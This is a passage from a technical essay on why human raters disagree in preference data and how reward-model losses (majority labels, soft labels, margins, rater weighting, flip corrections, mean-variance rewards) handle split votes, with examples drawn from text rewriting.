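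The premise about raters' errors also has a weakness, because raters often share the same errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists preferences for longer answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common sources of error in preference data. If each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the fluent rewrite with the wrong stairs, adding raters makes the wrong label more likely. A majority of three will choose that rewrite 65% of the time, and a majority of nine 73% of the time.

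Disagreement also follows patterns that purely random errors wouldn't produce. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reviews several examples. In DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, demographic factors predicted much of the disagreement. When trained assessors judged whether documents were relevant to a search, features of the document and the topic predicted where they would disagree, and further assessments didn't remove the disagreement. The study's own experts also disagreed, which the paper attributes to the different frameworks and norms they applied. Mistakes can also follow a pattern, though. For example, assessors may disagree about long documents because some of them stop reading early.

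### Diverging Preferences

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out why raters disagree by reading the pairs that divided them. The pairs came from two collections of chat answers for which each rater's judgment was available.

The first, MultiPref, has about 10,000 pairs, each with four raters from a pool of 189. The raters chose an answer or declared a tie, and said whether their choice was slightly or significantly better. The second, HelpSteer2, has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each, from a pool of roughly 1,000. These raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness instead of choosing between them, and the researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a significant one. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement.

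Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other.

These shares don't show that tastes differ. If four raters with the same preference each pick the wrong answer 12% of the time, they will disagree on about 39% of pairs. Strong preferences in opposite directions are harder to explain as small errors of judgment, but a rater who misses a serious mistake can also strongly prefer the wrong answer.

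The researchers therefore looked for causes in the texts. They drew up a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs in each collection, and three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each.

| Cause | What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
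| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How expert a reader to write for | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety | Whether safety justified a refusal | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | Whether the system should have attempted the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | An answer against a refusal | 5% | 4% |
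| Two kinds of refusal | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in an answer that raters missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because one pair can have several causes. All but one of the percentages are even, which suggests that they come from 50 pairs per collection. If so, the 44% for verbosity has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 58%.

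The three coders agreed moderately well. Kappa, which counted two coders as agreeing only when they listed exactly the same causes, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which counted overlapping lists as partial agreement, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of the disagreements involve factors such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt, and that most reflect individual preferences rather than raters' errors. The taxonomy can't fully support this conclusion. The coders inferred the causes from the texts and didn't ask the raters. Two chat answers nearly always differ in length, so it's hard to know whether length caused a disagreement unless pairs the raters agreed on are coded the same way. The taxonomy also has no category for raters who hurried or clicked the wrong button, as its "errors"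 are errors in the answers. A careless vote on a long and a short answer would probably count as a disagreement about verbosity.

### What reward models do with divided pairs

The study's second result doesn't depend on why raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each collection and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. For a model trained to predict the combined HelpSteer2 scores, the average gap between its scores for the two answers was 1.57 points on pairs where no rater opposed the majority's choice, 1.22 on diverging pairs, 1.34 on pairs with significant preferences on both sides, and 0.86 on pairs that most raters called a tie.

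Some gap on a divided pair is reasonable, since four of five raters may have preferred the same answer. But the pairs with strong preferences on both sides had a larger average gap than diverging pairs overall. In training, the rewriting system would learn to favour one side of these disputes almost as firmly as if all the raters had agreed.

The researchers next tested whether a reward model could at least identify the divided pairs. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. For an ordinary reward model, they treated a small gap between the two answers' rewards as the sign of division. They also trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each answer, so that an answer some raters love and others hate gets a wide distribution.

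| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every rater's label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance of the reward | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | | | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distribution model beat the best Bradley-Terry model by about 0.16 AUROC on each collection. The model that predicts a mean and a variance did so without losing accuracy. An AUROC of 0.615 is still modest, because the model ranks a divided pair below an agreed one 38% of the time.

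More surprisingly, training a Bradley-Terry model on every rater's label didn't help. In principle, when raters split two against two on a pair, the gap between the answers' scores should end up near 0. A likely reason is that the model has to predict from other pairs how divisive a new one will be, and a single score per answer can't represent divisiveness separately.

AI raters were no better at identifying pairs on which people disagreed. With a standard prompt for comparing chatbots, a language model picked a winner on 73.8% of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of the agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner on 57.3% of the diverging pairs and 64.6% of the agreed ones. A developer who uses an AI rater to label rewrites would therefore get little indication of which pairs people would disagree on.

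### Which causes carry over to rewriting

All of this evidence comes from chat, and there seems to be no comparable public study of split votes on rewrites. Some causes of disagreement probably apply to rewrites more than others do.

Refusals, which account for four of the ten causes of disagreement, should matter much less in rewriting. A system may decline to polish an insulting email, but few rewriting requests give it a reason to refuse. Disagreement about length should remain, but in a different form. The source text provides a natural length for comparison, and "shorten" means the rewrite should be shorter, but neither determines how much to cut. For instance, Shu and colleagues' rule required much deeper cuts than their own human writers made.

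Complexity may matter more, which is why Wu and colleagues wrote a separate policy for each level of language learner. Underspecified tasks are probably also common, since many rewriting instructions are only a few words long. Asking the user what "simplify" means would be sensible, but an AI rater may penalise it. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model score answers to underspecified prompts, those that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, and those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94.

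Errors should be easier to settle in rewriting than in chat, because a rater can check a rewrite against its source. German experts agreed much more on whether a simplification preserved meaning than on how simple it was. Raters of rewrites can also disagree about how much of the source to leave alone, a cause of disagreement missing from the chat taxonomy. Two raters may agree that a proofread letter has no errors left and still disagree about whether the system should have rephrased a clumsy but correct sentence.

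General preference data would be a poor place to test these guesses. Editing tasks made up only 0.41% of the 40 million pairs that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered for *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

### When opposed preferences go into one model

In early experiments, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences. The models tended to learn spurious cues, such as the format of the text, which is a reason not to simply train on everyone's preferences together.

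The way the loss works makes this plausible. Suppose each pair contains a formal office notice and a complete one, raters prefer the formal notice in half the pairs and the complete one in the other half, and the prompts don't indicate which the reader wanted. The labels then push the score for formality in opposite directions and roughly cancel out. If the preferred notices happen to contain more bullet points, the model can still lower its loss by rewarding bullet points.

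Liu and colleagues call this preliminary finding under-studied, kept it out of their main results and give no figures for it. They also found that they could avoid the conflicts and the spurious cues by writing down in advance what each pair's label was meant to reward. So the problem may be a missing description of what each rater wanted. If the prompt included "for a client" or "for Ana's team", the two kinds of label would no longer contradict each other.

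A better-documented experiment in the same work is relevant to how many bad labels are mistakes. Human annotators checked preference pairs under three conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each resulting set of pairs. The starting model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks.

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
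| Also a description of the task and guidelines for that pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full checking procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Telling annotators what to look for added 0.7 points, only slightly more than the differences of up to 0.6 points between the three sets of pairs before checking. The tools and the full procedure added another 2.1 points. Many labels in this data were apparently wrong in ways that checking could fix. But about three-quarters of the pairs had an objective answer, and over 70% of the tasks were information seeking or coding. Checking facts would help less with choosing between two rewrites of a meeting notice that are both faithful to the original.

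The benchmarks also limit what these gains show. Liu and colleagues observe that benchmark pairs tend to have a clear winner, so removing unclear pairs from training may raise the score without helping anyone whose preferences differ from the majority's. Their annotators followed set guidelines for each pair, which the researchers concede may miss minority preferences. Pairs were discarded if an annotator couldn't tell which answer was better.

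### What remains when both texts are correct

If disagreement were mostly about errors, removing the errors should leave raters with little in common. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which partially tests this with 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of creative and other original texts. The texts are responses to writing prompts, so there is no source text to preserve.

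The researchers first removed responses with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt, about 15% of the total. Eleven trained annotators then scored responses from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts didn't differ greatly in length.

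On average, four standard reward models chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time. Ying and colleagues contrast this with accuracies of up to 95% on RewardBench and conclude that current training mainly teaches models to detect objective errors.

The average should be interpreted with some care. One of the four models reached 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, which is far too high to be explained by guessing. Another, built for mathematics, has the same English results as a much larger model in all eight genres, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. The preferred and rejected texts were also only loosely matched in length, since the standard deviation of length in English was three times as large for the preferred texts as for the rejected ones.

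Noisy labels can't be the main reason for the low scores on the English pairs. A reward model that writes out its reasoning before judging predicted 81.8% of them correctly, so the annotators' choices must have followed a common pattern. (The paper's abstract attributes the 81.8% to generative reward models as a group, but the three it tested averaged 64.6% over both languages.) People can therefore share preferences about style that a standard reward model hasn't learned, and a developer shouldn't assume that all disagreement not caused by error is private taste. The benchmark can't measure how much taste people share, however, because it left out the pairs on which its annotators found no clear winner.

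For rewriting, this matters most once a system is reliable. When both versions of a letter keep all the facts and follow the instruction, the choice between them resembles the choices in this benchmark.

### The case for keeping the votes

Several recent papers argue that datasets should preserve disagreement. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) distinguish annotation error from what they call human label variation. Errors have invalid causes, such as carelessness, a misunderstood instruction or a faulty interface, while human label variation comes from real ambiguity or differences between people. They argue that researchers should keep this variation as an end in itself (the German "Selbstzweck") because it reflects the plurality of human values, not only because it might improve a model.

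They propose that developers choose raters the way survey researchers choose respondents, by defining the population and recruiting from each part of it. They also propose publishing each rater's answers, as HelpSteer2 eventually did, and collecting scores and comparisons together. When a system has to give one answer, Xu, Santosh and Plank suggest following courts, which issue one binding ruling but record the dissenting opinions.

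The distinction between annotation error and legitimate variation is difficult to apply, as they acknowledge. They cite Zhang and colleagues for the claim that fewer than a quarter of disagreements should count as pure annotation error, but that study had no category for careless raters. Under their definition, a rater who misunderstands an instruction makes an error, while disagreement caused by an ambiguous instruction is legitimate variation. If a developer writes "simplify" and means plainer words, she may think a rater who preferred fewer details was mistaken, although the rater did nothing wrong.

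The claim that variation has value in itself is also stronger for some votes than for others. It makes sense for the client and Ana's team, but it makes little sense for the vote that sent people to the west stairs, because that vote was a mistake.

A simpler argument for keeping individual votes doesn't depend on why raters disagree. A developer can compute a majority label from five votes at any time, but if she keeps only the label, she can no longer tell a 5–0 pair from a 3–2 pair. Storing votes that have already been collected costs almost nothing. The main expense is collecting several votes per pair, which a project can limit to a sample.

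The developer can then check the sample, starting with pairs where raters strongly preferred opposite rewrites. She can show each rater the source text again, along with a reason given by someone who disagreed. A rater who says "I missed that" made a mistake, and the developer can correct the label. If the raters understood the instruction differently, she can rewrite the instruction and collect new votes. If they understood it the same way and still disagree, she should keep both answers and record which readers each rater had in mind.

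## Training on labels that disagree

Suppose four raters compare the two versions of the meeting notice. Three choose A and one chooses B, and the developer finds no sign that anyone made a mistake. She has to turn the votes into a loss, and how she does this determines the gap d (as before, A's reward minus B's) that the reward model learns.

### Majority labels, separate votes and soft labels

The simplest method is to record A as the winner and use the ordinary loss, −log σ(d). Training on this pair keeps increasing d, just as it would if all four raters had chosen A.

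This treatment assumes that one rewrite is better and that raters who dissent are mistaken. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) cites figures in which annotators choosing between two summaries of a Reddit post agreed 72% of the time, and taking the most common answer of three annotators raised agreement to 77%.

The developer can also enter every vote as its own training example:

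loss = −3 log σ(d) − log σ(−d), with slope 4σ(d) − 3

The slope is 0 when σ(d) is 0.75, so the gap settles at log 3, or about 1.10. Below that value the three votes for A widen the gap, and above it the one vote for B narrows it.

A soft label uses the share of votes as the target:

loss = −0.75 log σ(d) − 0.25 log σ(−d), with slope σ(d) − 0.75

Multiplying this loss by 4 gives the loss for separate votes, so both are lowest at 1.10. The two methods differ only in how much each pair counts. With separate votes, a pair with eight raters has twice the influence of a pair with four, which is reasonable because its vote share is more precise. With soft labels, the two pairs count equally unless the developer weights them.

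Both treatments assume that the raters' split is worth predicting, whether it comes from taste or from error. They also depend on small samples. If 75% of all raters prefer A, a panel of four will split 3–1 for A only 42% of the time. It will choose A unanimously 32% of the time, split evenly 21% of the time and favour B 5% of the time. The soft labels still average 0.75, so a network that learns from many similar pairs should find a gap near 1.10. If the developer instead uses majority labels and drops the even splits, A wins about 94% of the remaining labels, and the best-fitting gap is 2.68.

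*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained Bradley-Terry reward models on both kinds of label, using pairs of chat answers with several judgments per pair. People judged the pairs in three of the collections, and ten existing reward models judged those in the fourth, PersonalLLM. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench and average loss on PPE, a benchmark built from chatbot users' votes. A model that gave each answer a 50% chance of being preferred would have a loss of 0.693.

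| Training data and model size | RewardBench accuracy: majority | RewardBench accuracy: soft | PPE loss: majority | PPE loss: soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1 billion parameters | 58.6% | 44.7% | 0.888 | 0.696 |
| HelpSteer2, 1 billion | 73.5% | 72.2% | 0.678 | 0.679 |
| HelpSteer3, 1 billion | 64.8% | 69.1% | 1.002 | 0.883 |
| PersonalLLM, 1 billion | 68.6% | 71.3% | 1.232 | 0.759 |
| MultiPref, 8 billion | 69.0% | 72.6% | 0.911 | 0.663 |
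| HelpSteer2, 8 billion | 85.1% | 87.1% | 0.669 | 0.732 |

Soft labels gave higher accuracy in four of the six comparisons. They also lowered the PPE loss in four, often by a lot, which suggests that majority labels had made the models overconfident. But soft labels didn't make the models well calibrated on new data, since only two of the six had a lower loss than predicting 50% for every pair.

The experiment may understate the difference between soft and majority labels. Fang and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each side, then discarded every pair with evenly split votes. For those pairs, a soft label of 0.5 would have pulled the reward gap to zero, as it does for undecided ratings, while a majority label would have required choosing a winner arbitrarily.

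### Discarding the pairs that divide raters

A developer who distrusts pairs on which raters disagree can drop them, just like undecided ratings. This assumes that the labels on those pairs are mostly noise, or at least that the model can learn the same preferences more efficiently from clear pairs.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, filtered both individual grades and whole pairs. Three to five annotators compared each pair of chat answers on a six-grade scale with no tie, ranging from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better". They could also reject both answers. For each pair, the researchers kept the three most similar grades, averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs whose three closest grades were still more than two points apart and the 22% whose average rounded to 0, leaving 7,118 pairs.

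This rule can erase the dissent over the meeting notice. Suppose the three raters who prefer A grade the difference as 2, 2 and 1 in A's favour, and the fourth as 2 in B's favour. The three most similar grades average 1.67, which rounds to 2, so the pair is recorded as "A is better", with nothing to distinguish it from a pair on which all four raters agreed.

Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw grades to 0.878 after all filtering. Removing answers that disagree always raises agreement, so the increase is not evidence that the remaining labels are closer to what people want.

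The reward model's scores are better evidence. Before a final extrapolation step, the best 70-billion-parameter model trained with the full filter scored 93.7 on RewardBench. Restoring the pairs with widely spread grades lowered the score to 92.7. Also averaging all the grades, instead of only the three most similar, lowered it further to 92.3. These differences are small, and the researchers chose each model's best checkpoint by its RewardBench score.

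The benchmark also favours filtering, because its pairs have a winner by design. Some contain a correct and an incorrect answer to the same mathematics problem.

Gooding and Mansoor instead tested their models on a random sample of 1,267 pairs, which included contested ones, and got a different result. They used human choices between summaries, which are closer to rewriting because each summary has a source text. From the pairs with more than one annotator, they built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one that reproduced the range of agreement in the data, and one chosen at random.

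The reward model trained on a range of agreement levels was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the least accurate. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores from the most accurate version of each model and experts' ratings of news summaries.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
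| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Training on high-agreement pairs worked best for factual consistency, while mixed pairs worked best for coherence and for choosing the important content. That pattern is plausible for rewriting too, since raters readily agree that a notice with the wrong day is worse but argue about which details to keep. However, Gooding and Mansoor note that their random set had nearly the same spread of agreement as the set designed to have a range. The results for these two sets still differ by 0.34 on factual consistency, so much of the variation in the table may come from which 2,000 pairs were in each set.

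The poor result from training on low-agreement pairs depends on the loss as well as on the pairs. The loss requires one text in each pair to be labeled the winner, but that label is arbitrary when raters split evenly, as they did 11 to 11 on one pair. A soft label of 0.5 might have made such pairs useful.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, the most divided pairs were poor training data when the loss required a winner. The studies disagree about moderately divided pairs, where the result depends heavily on the test set. Gooding and Mansoor also kept the number of training pairs constant, so their high-agreement set was no smaller than the others, whereas a real project that discards a third of its pairs has less data to train on.

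### Margins and weights that grow with agreement

A developer can keep the divided pairs but make the model separate the agreed ones further. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, calculate a margin from n judgments, of which k favour A:

m = |k − n/2| / (n/2)

The margin is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.5 for a 3–1 vote and 0 for an even split. It enters the loss for the recorded winner:

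loss = −log σ(d − m), with slope σ(d − m) − 1

At a gap of 1, the slope is −0.50 for a unanimous vote, −0.38 for a 3–1 vote and −0.27 for an even split, so training widens the gap faster when raters agree more. But the slope never reaches 0, so training keeps pushing the recorded winner's score up even when the vote is evenly split. The majority label has the same flaw. Using a margin assumes that agreement should produce larger gaps, but doesn't fix how large a gap each vote implies.

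Padmakumar and colleagues had only one human choice for most pairs, so they asked Llama 3 to judge each pair ten times, with some randomness in its answers. They used these AI judgments to set the size of the margin and the human choice to determine the preferred text. The formula takes an absolute value, so the margin doesn't depend on which text the AI judgments favoured. If the human chose A and all ten AI judgments favoured B, the model would still be trained to prefer A, with the largest possible margin of 1.

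To test directly whether a reward model's predictions follow the split among raters, three people looked at 150 pairs from six datasets and estimated how ten people would divide on each. The researchers did not filter the pairs for agreement. The correlation between predicted and estimated splits rose from 0.734 to 0.749 on pairs from the four datasets used in training, and from 0.377 to 0.488 on the two datasets not used in training. For summaries it rose from 0.468 to 0.585, but it fell for two other datasets.

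With 25 pairs per dataset, chance alone could account for changes of this size. A correlation of 0.468 on 25 pairs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.73. The researchers downloaded the baseline reward model but trained the new one themselves and searched for a good learning rate, which may explain some of the gain. Repeated answers from one AI rater are also a doubtful substitute for answers from many people, since Zhang and colleagues found that an AI rater gave little indication of which chat pairs people disagree on.

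Wang and colleagues compared a margin loss with a weighted loss, basing both on raters' stated preference strength instead of their agreement. The weighted loss is −m log σ(d), where m runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". Reward models trained from scratch scored 91.5 on RewardBench with either the plain loss or the margin loss, and 92.7 with the weighted loss.

The researchers suggest that this is because the margin loss heavily penalises some correct predictions. If the model already favours the right answer by 1 point and the raters called it much better, the margin loss is 2.13, while the weighted loss is 0.94. They also argue that weighting by preference strength reduces the effect of rater errors, which are more common on slight preferences. The same reasoning would support weighting by rater agreement, which this experiment didn't test.

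### Weighting the raters

A 3–1 vote may be weaker evidence for the majority's choice if the dissenter is the most accurate rater. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a method for this problem, originally to combine doctors' assessments of patients. In its simplest form for pairs, rater k picks the better rewrite with probability a(k), and raters err independently. If neither rewrite, A or B, is favoured beforehand, the odds that A is better start at 1. Rater k's vote multiplies those odds by a(k) / (1 − a(k)) if it is for A and divides them by the same quantity if it is for B.

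Suppose the three raters who chose A are each right 60% of the time and the one who chose B is right 90% of the time. The odds that A is better are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 / 9 = 0.375, a probability of 27%, so the single vote for B outweighs the three for A.

The developer doesn't know these accuracies at the start, so the method first treats all raters as equally good and estimates the probable winner of each pair. It then estimates each rater's accuracy from how often she chose the probable winners, recalculates the winners with those accuracies, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Raters must judge overlapping pairs for this to work. The full version also estimates each rater's error rate separately for each true answer. If votes are recorded by screen position, it could detect raters who favour the right-hand text, as the readers in the German simplification study did.

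Dawid and Skene's model treats a pair as simply having a better and a worse text. Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues published in 2013, adds rater reliability to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(rater k chooses A) = η(k) × σ(d) + (1 − η(k)) × σ(−d)

A rater with reliability η = 1 follows the shared scores, and one with η = 0.5 guesses. Training fits the scores and the reliabilities together. If a reward model supplies the scores, one rater per pair could be enough, because training can compare her choices with predictions learned from other people's choices. This works only if the network doesn't just memorise her votes.

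Both methods assume that raters share one scale and differ only in how accurately they apply it. They can do harm when tastes differ. Suppose 70% of an office's raters want formal notices and 30% want complete ones, and they judge many pairs in which one notice is more formal and the other more complete. A single scale fits best if it rewards formality, and the 30% then appear to be wrong nearly every time. Crowd-BT gives them an η close to 0, which makes the loss treat each of their votes as a vote for the other notice. Each time they choose the complete notice, the formal one's score rises. Restricting η to 0.5 or more prevents this reversal, but the minority's votes then have almost no effect on the scores.

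A developer can also weight each training example without considering who rated it. A weight of 0 removes an example, and a weight of 2 counts it twice. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) start with a small set of carefully labelled target pairs. They train a reward model on a large, noisy collection, measure its loss on the target pairs, and calculate how a small change in each training example's weight would have changed that loss. They then adjust the weights and train again.

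The large collection held about 156,000 votes from visitors to a public chatbot website, and the target pairs concerned science, mathematics and coding. On held-out pairs from the target field, a reward model with 500 million parameters had a loss of 0.663 without weights, which isn't much better than guessing, and 0.557 with learned weights. When the researchers added examples that the website had flagged as bots or attacks, weighting recovered the lost performance in almost every case.

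The science labels came from qualified annotators or automatic checks, so the test pairs had reliable winners, which favours weights that suppress contested votes. Some of the gain must also come from choosing examples on relevant subjects, which is unrelated to disagreement. The method can't distinguish an unreliable vote from a reliable vote about something else.

Driss and colleagues also tried simpler methods that score every example and keep only those with the highest scores. The best of these methods reached a loss of 0.619, compared with 0.578 for weighting in the same comparison. When the simpler methods kept only a small share of the data, the remaining preferences leaned towards longer answers, especially with two of the three methods. Filtering for reliability can therefore make a bias stronger than it was in the full data.

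For rewriting, the target set could be a few hundred pairs that careful raters have checked against the source. One test combined general chat votes with varying numbers of science pairs. However many science pairs were available, using 250 to set the weights and the rest for ordinary training worked better than training on them all. The target raters' taste would shape the whole reward model, so if only Ana's teammates labelled the target set, the model would favour notices that give reasons. Weighting alone also doesn't limit the score gap that a majority label produces. A weight multiplies the slope by a constant, so training on a 3–1 pair at half weight still widens its gap without limit, only more slowly.

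### Correcting for a known flip rate

Repeat judgments give the developer an estimate of how often raters name the wrong side. Suppose 90% of raters truly prefer A, and every rater flips 20% of the time. The share who choose A is then

0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74

An ordinary Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes learns a gap of 1.05, although the true preferences imply 2.20. With p for the true share, q for the observed share and e for the flip rate, the developer can work backwards:

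q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p), so p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

With q = 0.74 and e = 0.20, p is 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.90.

One way to use this in training is to add the flips to the model's prediction. The loss for a vote for A becomes

loss = −log[(1 − e) × σ(d) + e × σ(−d)]

The corrected loss is Crowd-BT with the same known reliability, 1 − e, for every rater. It mainly reduces the influence of votes that contradict a large score gap. If the model scores B 4 points above A, one vote for A has a slope of −0.98 under the ordinary loss and −0.05 under the corrected one. This protects the reward model from careless votes on clear pairs. But if the model has learned to score the wrong explanation of the lease clause much higher, the first lawyer's vote for the right one will hardly change the scores.

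A second form corrects the loss itself, so that flips cancel out on average:

loss = [−(1 − e) log σ(d) + e log σ(−d)] / (1 − 2e)

With e = 0.20, the slope is σ(d) − 1.33 for a vote for A and σ(d) + 0.33 for a vote for B, so the votes act as soft labels of 1.33 and −0.33. If 74% of votes favour A, the average label is 0.90, which is the share that would favour A without the errors. But if a pair has only one vote, its loss can fall below zero and keep falling as the gap grows. This form therefore needs many votes on similar pairs, or some other restraint on the scores.

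Label smoothing, a common remedy for noisy labels, shrinks the gap and makes the model less confident, while a flip correction does the opposite. Smoothing gives every recorded winner a soft label such as 0.80 instead of 1. In the example, the average label would be 0.64 and the gap 0.59, compared with 1.05 from the uncorrected votes.

The result depends heavily on the flip rate, as the 3–1 vote shows.

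| Assumed flip rate | True share implied by a 3–1 vote | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 10% | 81% | 1.47 |
| 20% | 92% | 2.40 |
| 25% | 100% | No limit |

The small repeat test on personalised chat answers was consistent with flip rates from about 12% to 31%, so the corrected gap could be almost anything above 1.5. A single rate is also unlikely to fit every pair. Above all, the correction assumes that the dissenting vote is partly error. If the fourth rater dissented because they want to know why the meeting moved, assuming a 20% flip rate more than doubles a gap that was already correct.

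A constant flip rate below 50% never changes which rewrite has more support, so the correction mostly leaves pairwise accuracy unchanged when data are plentiful. Developers would have to look at calibration or the trained rewriter to see its effect.

### A reward with a mean and a variance

Fang and colleagues study the kind of reward model that helped Zhang and colleagues to identify divided pairs, one that gives each output a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. If readers' rewards for each rewrite follow independent normal distributions, then

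P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. A 3–1 vote requires the fraction inside the brackets to be 0.67. The means can therefore be far apart if readers vary a great deal, or close together if they vary little.

When votes on two rewrites split evenly, those votes alone can't show whether the pair divides readers or leaves them indifferent. A model that gives each rewrite's score a mean and a standard deviation predicts an even split whenever the two means are equal, whatever the standard deviations are. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by ten also leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. Only comparisons with other rewrites could distinguish divided readers from indifferent ones.

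Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels for each output, which they call anchors. The labels record whether its quality is above a low threshold and above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of readers place a notice above the first and 50% above the second. These percentages lie 1 and 0 standard deviations from the centre of a normal distribution, which gives

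s = (1 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 1 and r = 0 + 1 × 1 = 1

If only 69% of readers place another notice above the low threshold, and 50% again place it above the high one, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2. The two notices are equally good on average, but readers disagree more about the second.

The training loss adds the anchor labels to the soft-label loss. The anchors improved accuracy on RewardBench in most settings, sometimes greatly. With 8 billion parameters and MultiPref data, the model with a mean and a variance rose from 78.3% to 82.9%, while the ordinary soft-label model reached 72.6%. On HelpSteer2, the best anchored model scored only 0.6 points higher than the unanchored one. Gains on PPE never exceeded 2.2 points at either model size in the table above.

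Some of the anchored models' improvement may also come from imitating a better judge. Readers didn't supply the anchors. The researchers took scores from an AI rater or an existing reward model and split the outputs into three bands at the 25th and 75th percentiles. The existing reward model scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, and the baselines were trained without this extra information. A fairer comparison would give an ordinary Bradley-Terry model the same anchor labels.

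The source of the anchors also affects what the variance means. A single AI score puts each text in one band and doesn't capture disagreement between people. To get the percentages the method needs for rewriting, a developer could ask several readers whether each notice is acceptable and whether it is good.

### What reaches the rewriter

How often the trained system writes A instead of B depends on the gap and on β, the strength of the penalty in reinforcement learning. The figures in the table hold if the fine-tuned system was equally likely to write either notice.

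| Treatment of the votes | Gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label of 0.75 | 1.10 | 75% | 90% | 99.998% |
| 3–1 vote, corrected for 20% flips | 2.40 | 92% | 99% | Over 99.999% |
| Majority labels from panels of four | 2.68 | 94% | 99.5% | Over 99.999% |

When trained with soft labels, the rewriter reproduces the raters' split only if the KL penalty weight β is 1. With a weaker penalty, it almost always produces the more popular version, even if the reward model predicts the vote perfectly. If the system instead keeps the highest-scoring of several samples, only the ranking of the scores matters.

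Fang and colleagues' experiments fit this distinction. They used reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a chat model with 1 billion parameters, and a larger reward model, UltraRM, scored its answers to 500 new prompts. When the reward models were used only to pick the best of up to 64 answers, the soft-label models, the majority-label models and the unanchored model with a mean and a variance did about equally well. Under PPO, the majority-label model and the unanchored model soon made the answers worse, according to UltraRM. With the anchored models, training stayed stable and the answers scored well throughout.

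Large reward gaps on contested pairs are a likely cause of the majority-label model's decline, because PPO responds to the size of the gaps. The unanchored model declined even though it also trained on soft labels, so soft labels alone didn't prevent the decline. Its pairwise loss doesn't fix the scale of its means, which may have contributed. But UltraRM is a reward model too, and people might have judged the answers differently.

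The variance can also change which output the system selects. Fang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean and found that using this more cautious score selected answers with higher UltraRM scores. Such a score favours whichever of the two notices with a mean of 1 divides readers less, which suits an announcement to the whole office. In a creative task, it could favour inoffensive rewrites that nobody particularly wants.

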